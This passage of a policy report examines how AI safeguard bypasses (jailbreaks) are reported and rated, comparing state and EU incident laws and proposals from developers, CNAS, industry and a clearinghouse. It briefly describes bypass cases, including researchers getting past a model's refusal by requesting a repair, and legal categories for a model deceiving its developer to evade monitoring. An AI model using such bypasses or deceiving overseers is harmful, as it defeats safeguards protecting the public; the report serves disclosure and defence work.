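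The draft is a first attempt, and Anthropic has asked academics, governments and other companies to criticize it. Its immediate aim is to let developers and officials describe a bypass in the same terms, which they could not do in June. A scale can do this without an arbiter if both sides disclose their scores for each axis and their evidence.

Even with agreed terms, a severity rating would not account for the setting in which a model runs, which the developer often doesn't know. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations will not adjust the ratings for their own setting, just as most never did with CVSS scores.

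## Incident reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

CJS is voluntary, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require the developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to governments. None of these laws uses a severity scale. Almost every incident they cover involves harm that has already happened, so they would not have required an incident report about the Amazon finding or the universal bypasses that the UK institute found in OpenAI's models.

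The California and EU laws are in force as of December 2026. California's took effect in January 2026. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

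### The definition that three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
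- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second kind depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder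 or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a rough test of capability gain, but the baseline differs from that of CJS, under which an assessor scores the gain as zero if other widely available models give the same help. Under SB 53, only sources such as textbooks and websites count, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

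The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy these definitions almost word for word. The main differences are in the deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, counted either from that point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. All three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

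The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they let the states fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report.

### The European rules

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

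The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, is much wider than the American one. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

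Exact deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and those that don't can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A signatory must send its first report within:

- two days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
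- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

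There is less official guidance on what counts as "serious". In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force |
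| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
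| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must keep it confidential (Article 78 of the Act) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 of the Act) |

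The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025).

### One bypass, with and without harm

Two invented cases show what these definitions include and exclude. In the first, a cloud company that resells a frontier model finds a universal bypass. Using it, the company gets the model to produce, among other things, expert-level chemical weapon instructions that aren't in any book or on any website. The company tells only the developer, and nobody is harmed.

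In the second case, criminals find the same bypass, follow the instructions and release the chemical in an office building. Three people die and the damage comes to $20 million. Since the state laws depend so much on numbers, the table also shows the result if 60 people die.

| Law | Demonstration, nobody harmed | Attack with 3 deaths | Attack with 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not reportable | Uncertain, probably not reportable | Reportable within 15 days |
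| New York, from 2027 | Not reportable, unless the state adds a rule | Uncertain, probably not reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Not reportable | Uncertain, probably not reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| European Union | Not a serious incident, but may require an updated risk report | Reportable within 10 days under the Code | Reportable within 10 days under the Code |

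The demonstration fits none of the four American categories. The reseller used the model through its normal interface and never accessed the weights. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the harm category and the loss of control category. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a bypass a person manipulates the model. The finding probably reveals a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, but a developer has to report such a risk only once harm has resulted. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Even if the technique were spreading on social media, the developer would have no duty to report it until somebody used it.

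New York could later require developers to report bypasses, because the new office may consider extra reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A developer might challenge such a rule, since the Act's examples mostly concern follow-up information after an incident.

The state laws still bar the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, so it could keep quiet about the bypass but could not safely announce that nobody had found one. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework. If it has promised in that framework to tell officials about serious bypasses, breaking the promise can lead to the same fine as failing to report an incident.

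In the EU, the demonstration is not a serious incident because it has not led to any of the listed harms. But signatories of the Code also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and the Code lists a "near miss" as an example. If the developer had argued that its safeguards would stop people getting weapons advice, a universal bypass would be a good reason for an update. The developer might reply that a controlled demonstration was never close to causing harm, or that it had already fixed the problem. The Code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time", and the company must then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The office could therefore learn of the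 bypass, but perhaps weeks later.

The hardest case under the state laws is the attack in which a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed three people. The law requires harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On a strict reading, that risk materialises only when casualties or damage exceed the threshold. On a looser reading, it materialises once the model has helped make a chemical weapon, and any resulting harm counts. The strict reading fits the wording better. The looser one has some support, because a single injury is enough for an incident involving stolen weights or loss of control, and it would be odd to require 51 casualties when the weapon is chemical.

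A lawyer could also argue that the developer lost control of its model when the criminals bypassed the safeguards, in which case one injury would be enough. This argument is less convincing because the definition of catastrophic risk lists help with weapons and escape from control separately, which suggests that the legislature saw them as different. No court has settled either point.

Because the attack killed 60 people, it is reportable in all three states if the model's help was expert-level and contributed materially. The 24-hour rule would probably also apply if the criminals still have some of the chemical.

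The EU result is simpler because people died, the model's answer led to their deaths at least indirectly, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code's drafters evidently had bypasses in mind, since its reporting rules mention "circumventions of systemic risk mitigations" among the causes that a company must analyse, though some might dispute whether a bypass is "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system.

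The state laws are much weaker on cyberattacks. Suppose the criminals had used a bypass to get help breaking into hospital networks and caused $2 billion in damage. The damage exceeds the threshold, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision, and these criminals chose the targets and directed the work. A prosecutor might argue that the model evaded its developer's control, but it did what its users wanted. The developer might therefore have no duty to report the attack. In the EU, it would have five days to report, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

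### Severity as a threshold

The state laws mostly treat severity as a yes-or-no question of whether an event meets the definition. An event with 60 deaths has the same reporting deadline as one with 6,000. Fines vary with the severity of the violation, such as how badly a company failed to report, rather than the severity of the bypass.

The EU Code comes closer to ranking harms, because it sets different deadlines for them. A company must report a disrupted power grid eight days sooner than a death. This order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency rather than severity, since a grid failure can keep spreading while officials wait for the report, and early notice may help them contain it. A small attack on critical infrastructure could therefore be more urgent under the Code than a much deadlier poisoning.

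The developer first judges whether an incident meets the definition. In the chemical attack, it would have to decide whether the instructions were expert-level, whether they contributed materially and whether something similar was already public. An assessor scoring capability gain under CJS faces much the same questions, with the same room for disagreement. If the developer decides that the incident falls short on any of these points, it files nothing, and the state has no report to review.

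In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. An attorney general could later show that those facts were in an employee's inbox. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company there could somewhat more easily claim that it had never made the connection.

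### Reports from outsiders and employees

In California, outsiders can report directly to the state through a confidential online portal that the Office of Emergency Services runs for developers and the public, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels. In all three states, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

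The reseller in the first case could submit its finding in California, but the form must include a place to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and this one doesn't. SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from public records requests, but it is unclear whether this protects a report about an event outside the definition. Other exemptions might apply, but a finder would be wise to leave out the prompts and the model's answers.

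In the EU, signatories of the Code must help users and other third parties report serious incidents to the company or the AI Office by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This is weaker than California's portal and, like the portal, covers only serious incidents.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. This protection applies even if the danger has not yet caused harm. An engineer on the safeguards team who reasonably believed that the unrepaired bypass posed such a danger could therefore report it to the attorney general, even though the company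 would have no duty to do so.

None of these protections cover the people who find most outside bypasses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies which evaluate models for a developer get no protection from retaliation. Bounty hunters, business partners and independent researchers are not employees either, so the ban on contracts that silence employees does not affect the non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes for weapons-related bypasses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which SB 53 cites approvingly, argued for a safe harbour for outside researchers, but the legislature did not include one. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section.

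The EU goes a little further. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that a signatory does not retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information on systemic risks that they obtained through work for the company. That could include a contracted tester but probably excludes a researcher who never worked for the developer. The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects contractors as well as employees, to people who report breaches of the Act, but a safeguard bypass is not in itself a breach.

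### Filings so far

None of the four jurisdictions has published official figures on incident filings. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's page for these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as of August 2026. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. The EU Code has no provision for publishing incident reports or the number received.

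California's summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot get the full reports through records requests, and the versions that go to legislators and the governor may have redactions to protect trade secrets. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, the first summary could well show none. That would be weak evidence about safeguards, since a developer could receive dozens of serious bypass reports in a year without having to file any incident reports.

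### Whether near misses should be reportable

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, as the safety research literature does, but notes that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, defined "safety incident" to include certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as Willkie Farr & Gallagher reported. National Law Review lists among these events a critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. A safeguard bypass demonstrated to the developer would arguably have qualified as both. The amended Act, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares with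 California's SB 53, omits this category.

Supporters of near-miss reporting usually point to aviation. Crashes are too rare to teach investigators everything they need to know, so investigators also study events that ended safely. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The law also requires reports of some harmless events. For instance, an airline must immediately notify accident investigators if an aircraft's flight controls fail, even if it lands safely.

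The argument applies well to rare AI disasters. If states learn of a weakness only after more than 50 people have been killed or injured, the report comes too late to prevent the harm the law was meant to prevent. According to SB 53's findings, reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", which is hard to do with reports of past catastrophes. The law already requires developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The legislature could apply the same test to bypasses, since it's hard to see why a developer should have to report that deception but not a bypass that gives a user weapon instructions.

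Outside testers find universal bypasses so often that a duty to report every one would swamp a small state office. A duty limited to universal bypasses that yield expert-level help with weapons would avoid this problem, and developers could report the rest in batches. Large developers already have to send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois will require the same once their laws take effect, and lawmakers could add bypasses to these summaries. However, somebody would have to decide which bypasses are serious enough to fall under the narrow duty, and for now that would again be the developer.

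Another objection to covering near misses is that details of a working bypass could leak. If all four laws covered them, five public bodies could hold those details, since Illinois requires two copies. A description of a bypass may be all an attacker needs, whereas a description of a near miss in aviation rarely helps anyone cause a crash. The state laws reduce this danger because they require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and, in some cases, whether it involved internal use. A developer can provide all of that without revealing the technique. Under the EU Code, the full report on a serious incident must describe the inputs that led to the harmful answer, so a near-miss system would be safer if it were modelled on the state forms.

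The most serious objection is that developers might stop looking for near misses. Harm usually comes to light whether or not a company investigates, but companies learn of most near misses by testing their models or inviting others to test them. If each discovery creates a legal duty, a developer can reduce its duties by commissioning fewer tests. The June suspension makes this worry more realistic, because state officials may pass incident reports to the federal government.

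Aviation deals with this problem by protecting people who report. The state AI laws give developers no comparable protection, and in Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a fine. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. A duty to report near misses could easily make developers less willing to test if it came without such protection. Even protected developers could avoid reporting by not testing, so lawmakers would probably need to require some outside testing as well.

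Voluntary sharing partly fills the gap. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, a member could share the reseller's finding with its competitors immediately. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, and a member can legally keep a finding to itself.

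## Proposals for who should decide severity

Under most incident laws, a developer can keep a bypass report to itself if the bypass hasn't hurt anyone, and its own severity rating may then be the only one. Researchers, think tanks and legislators have proposed alternatives. Some would leave the rating to the developer but let outsiders check it. Others would give the finder, an industry body, a government agency or an independent clearinghouse a say in the rating.

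Most of the proposals combine decisions about how severe a finding is, what to do about it, and who should hear of it. These decisions can be made separately. CERT/CC rated the two chatbot bypasses of 2025 as low severity but contacted seven companies because the techniques worked on so many products. The UK AI Security Institute's bypasses of GPT-5.6 were universal, yet few people received the details, and OpenAI still released the models.

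Severity depends on what a bypass lets an attacker do. The right response also depends on whether a repair exists and how many legitimate users a shutdown would harm. Who should be told depends mainly on which other models share the weakness and who can help without leaking it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department responded without publishing a severity rating that anyone could check.

### The developer, with an outside appeal

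Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers make the first rating and publish the rubric they use. A specialist in biosecurity or cybersecurity should be able to use the rubric to determine whether a submission counts as high severity. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with the rating could ask an independent expert to assess the submission against the same rubric. If the developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would be included in published statistics.

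Suppose a bounty hunter's technique gets answers to nine out of ten weapons questions, and the developer grades it as minor. Under this plan, the hunter could point to the criterion the technique meets, and an outside biologist could check the nine answers. The developer would still make the final decision, but to keep its grade, it would have to publicly record that it had overruled a qualified outsider.

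A developer can rate a report faster than anyone else and has much of the best evidence. It can rerun the technique the same day, try variants and search its logs for signs of misuse. Its main weakness is that it has an incentive to rate reports too low, since a high rating can delay a release or attract the government's attention.

The appeal only partly corrects for this. Some finders who think a rating is too low will appeal, but many won't. A developer could routinely underrate reports, raise the rating whenever someone appealed, and truthfully report that none of its ratings had been overridden. A better test of bias would be to have independent experts rate a random sample of all reports without seeing the developer's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings differed and in which direction.

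A detailed rubric could also help attackers. In biology, they might learn from it which answers matter most, so developers may need to share parts of it only with accredited finders. This is less of a problem in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has already published its draft scale and its list of blocked uses for Fable 5.

### The finder, with a right to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want to narrow the non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but the finder could describe the work publicly at a high level once the developer had fixed the bypass or a reasonable disclosure period had passed. Before then, the finder could tell government institutions and any other developers whose models had the same weakness.

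A report would then go to the developer with a deadline. The finder could not impose a severity rating, but the developer would have to choose one knowing that a competing account might soon appear.

Finders know how long a technique took to develop and how often it failed, but they often cannot judge whether a chemical procedure would work. They also cannot see whether anyone else is using the technique. They may exaggerate, and the restrictions on what they can publish make exaggeration hard to detect. If a finder announced a severe bypass without publishing the prompts or answers, the public would have little more evidence than it had in the dispute between Pliny and Anthropic.

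Still, there is good reason to keep the prompts secret, because publishing one that works could help people who want to build weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But forbidding all publication is also risky, because finders have more reason to wait if they are guaranteed a publication date. They point to an independent researcher who recently disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning about vendors that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

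Even a high-level description of a bypass can reveal too much if the technique is simple. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by asking for a repair instead of a review, and knowing that gives an attacker most of what they would need. Agreements should therefore list what a finder may publish, such as the affected models, the severity rating and how long the fix took.

The deadline is also less effective when a dangerous bypass remains unfixed, as Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests. In that case, permission to alert governments and other developers matters more than permission to publish.

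### An industry body

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, a company that receives a report of a bypass can share it with the other five participating companies, which can then test their own models. The finder cannot make the first company share it. The agreement does not cover severity ratings, so each company still rates the bypass for itself.

Members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, but little else is known about how they use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a serious bypass usually reaches the other five companies within a day or not at all.

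The Forum could rate findings itself, using the scale it proposed in November 2026. Its members have the engineers and models to test a technique quickly on several companies' products, so a joint rating would be better informed than one from a company that had tested only its own model.

However, all the members would benefit from low ratings. A company that rated a competitor's bypass harshly could expect the same when its own model was bypassed. Since June, companies also have reason to fear that a high rating for one of them could lead the government to restrict others. Competition might encourage some honesty, but it could also encourage members to overrate bypasses of models from companies outside the Forum.

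The industry could reduce the problem by writing the severity scale and supplying test results, but leaving disputed ratings to someone else. CVSS is widely accepted even though vendors helped write it.

### A government agency

CNAS has the most detailed plan for government. Ben Hayum, a research assistant there, proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), in which a report would pass through six steps:

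1. The agencies receive the report.
2. They reproduce the attack and try variants of it.
3. They test it on models from across the industry.
4. They rate its severity on the four CNAS axes.
5. They share the result within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.
6. The government chooses a response to match the rating.

The mildest response would be to patch the bypass. Stronger ones include making wider repairs to the safeguards, allowing access only to users with verified identities and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also protect likely targets. If a bypass gave more people help with cyberattacks, for example, officials could help secure the systems those people might attack.

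With such a process, Amazon could have sent its paper to technical staff, and the severity rating would not have depended on what Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The agencies could also have compared Fable 5 with its competitors on harder problems without relying on Anthropic's results.

The NSA knows more than any developer about what foreign attackers can already do. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a bypass that works on a Chinese model. CNAS does not address that conflict or explain how the agencies would stop a researcher who had signed no agreement from publishing before the agencies authorised disclosure.

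The process could also be slow, since CNAS sets no deadlines and testing variants across the industry could take weeks. The agencies could issue a provisional rating within a day and revise it as results came in. Officials could then order a short pause in an emergency without treating that rating as final.

The most serious objection is that politicians could direct the raters. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and officials dismissed Moussouris's technical review partly by attacking her politics. CNAS sensibly says the process should inform the government's decisions rather than make them, but its plan would not give the developer a right to see the evidence or contest the rating.

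Some additions would make political interference harder. Technical staff could sign and date their rating before senior officials choose a response, and any order restricting a model could be required to cite that rating. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could provide a second rating. An administration could still ignore both ratings, but courts and Congress would have a record of what its experts concluded.

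The government already has a clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE. The White House (2026) announced it in July and says it has begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities from many industries. The announcement does not mention safeguard bypasses. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the clearinghouse's members as the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. If the clearinghouse also covered bypasses, their severity would be decided by these officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning in June. They have real power to act but little independence from the president.

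### What the bills in Congress would change

As of early December 2026, Congress has three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals focus mainly on whole models, but they would affect who could check a bypass rating and what consequences a developer would face for a high one.

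Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed private verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to an Under Secretary, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

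A verifier with continuing access to a company could check how the company rates bypasses. But each developer would hire its own verifier, giving the verifier a reason to keep that developer happy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would therefore start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when there was "a robust market that can resist capture".

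The July version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with some exceptions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Federal reporting could therefore add another recipient without replacing the state offices.

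Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then refuse approval over a severe bypass found during testing, before the public had access, but developers would have even more reason to dispute a high rating.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see bypass reports as they arrived, which would weaken the companies' control over the evidence. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

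A bill from Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues would let regulators choose emergency measures based on the severity of a threat, including throttling a model's capabilities (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Intermediate options would improve on the June directive, but regulators would still need a credible way to judge severity.

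Two other bills focus on collecting information. Three House members introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) six days after the Fable 5 directive. It would create a voluntary reporting programme at NIST. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill supports common definitions and a national database of flaws. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), also aims to improve tracking of security and safety incidents. Common definitions would make severity ratings easier to compare, even if each developer still assigned its own.

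### A hazard scale for models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels. Its examples are nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories must handle different pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels.

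Federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. This limit would help protect against political misuse, although officials could still disagree about what counts as a national security risk.

The scale would measure how dangerous a model is, not how serious a particular bypass is. A model could remain at the highest level even if a finder obtained only crude ransomware from it. The June dispute between Sacks and Anthropic was partly about this difference.

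The two kinds of rating could be combined. A model's hazard level would set an upper limit on the harm from a complete bypass, and the bypass rating would estimate how much of that harm an attacker could cause. For instance, a developer might have to report any universal bypass of a model at the top hazard level within a day, but could report a similar bypass of a weaker model later.

The comparison with nuclear facilities is limited because a facility's hazard depends largely on the material it holds, while the danger an AI model adds also depends on what other available models can do. The agencies would therefore have to review the levels often, and the companies would have a strong interest in the outcome of each review.

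### An independent clearinghouse

In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle bypasses of models already in use. It would have four functions:

- **Receiving reports:** It would accept reports from users and outside researchers all year, after checking their identities.
- **Grading:** It would use one rubric, written with input from all frontier developers, and ask outside specialists to check the most serious answers.
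- **Coordinating repairs:** It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share defences.
- **Rewarding and publishing:** It would pay bounties from money that developers contributed, help finders publish with credit, and report how often each model had bypasses, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

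Barton-Cooper could have turned to the clearinghouse when xAI did not answer him. It could have received his unredacted evidence securely, asked a chemist whether the instructions would work, and then alerted xAI and other affected companies together. If xAI had still done nothing, the delay would eventually have counted in the published repair times.

A clearinghouse could compare findings across companies, and its reputation would depend on fair ratings. But developers would pay for its bounties, so they might threaten to withdraw if they disliked the results. Fixed contributions over several years would reduce that risk. Independence would also require rules about who grades which findings. FAR.AI, for example, has the expertise to help grade reports, but should not grade disputed findings about its own clients, which include OpenAI.

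*A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an earlier plan by Longpre and others. The plan proposed a standard flaw report, legal and technical safe harbours for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would streamline communication across the industry and keep a public record of known flaws and efforts to fix them. MIT News, summarising an article in Wired, says that large AI companies would also provide infrastructure for outside researchers.

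This plan covered many kinds of flaw, including racial bias in medical imaging. Public records suit such problems because patients and doctors need to know about them. For bypasses that produce weapons advice, the public record would have to omit the technique. The plan's main contribution was to make one organisation responsible for coordinating reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version also has that organisation grade their severity.

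### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of this plan now exists as FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released as a demonstration on 1 July. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations without it could take a day or more of filling in forms.

A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to the appropriate authorities instead. For other flaws, the system requires only six fields and offers up to 30. It then produces a standard, machine-readable report and suggests recipients for the reporter to choose from.

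CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Specialists review it and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. CERT/CC can also publish a vulnerability note or assign the flaw a number in the public CVE catalogue.

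The system mainly addresses who hears about a finding. It gathers information that helps recipients judge severity, but two developers could still give the same report different ratings. CERT/CC could publish its own assessment, as it did in 2025.

Developers have so far responded to FLARE-AI mostly by giving advice. Longpre and colleagues consulted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one of the paper's authors works at Google. SpaceXAI does not appear among those consulted. Several of the paper's collaborators committed to connecting with the system, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, which the announcement did not name. Anthropic's Fable 5 programme already grants most of the disclosure rights that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, but only for cyber bypasses of one model.

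A central store of bypass reports would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI avoids much of it by not keeping reports. Reporters can generate a report, download it and decide where to send it, though recipients still need to protect their copies.

A clearinghouse that grades findings would find it harder to avoid storing evidence, because its raters would need to see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it could host shared data for training classifiers. It could keep ratings and dates in one database, store prompts and answers separately on systems without internet access, and delete the most dangerous material once nobody needed it. It should keep less material than a developer would, but for a stated period that includes time for an appeal, so that disputed ratings can be checked.

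Capacity may be a harder problem than security for a bypass clearinghouse. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) reported that AI-assisted discovery was increasing the work of checking and repairing software flaws, but stressed that more reports did not necessarily mean more risk. A clearinghouse would need to reserve its specialists for findings that might enable serious harm and leave the rest to developers. It would also need staff on duty around the clock, because seven weeks, the time CERT/CC gave the first chatbot companies in 2025, would be far too long to leave a dangerous bypass unrated.

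### Dividing the decisions

The proposals assign the three decisions in very different ways:

| Proposal | Who rates severity | Who chooses the response | Who decides whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rubric and narrower NDAs | Developer, after a possible outside appeal | Developer | Developer and finder, within the agreed limits |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Each company | Each company | The member that has the finding |
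| CNAS process | CAISI and the NSA | US government | CAISI and the NSA |
| November hazard scale | Federal agencies, for models only | Federal agencies set the required safeguards | No general rule for bypass findings |
| Independent clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers, under an embargo | Clearinghouse |
| FLARE-AI | Each recipient | Each recipient | Reporter |

Giving one body all three decisions saves time, but it can distort the rating. If a high score automatically takes a model offline, the developer will fight the score, and a cautious rater may choose a lower one to avoid the consequences. An official who already wants to restrict the company has an incentive to choose a higher one. A rater with no power over the response has less reason to adjust the score.

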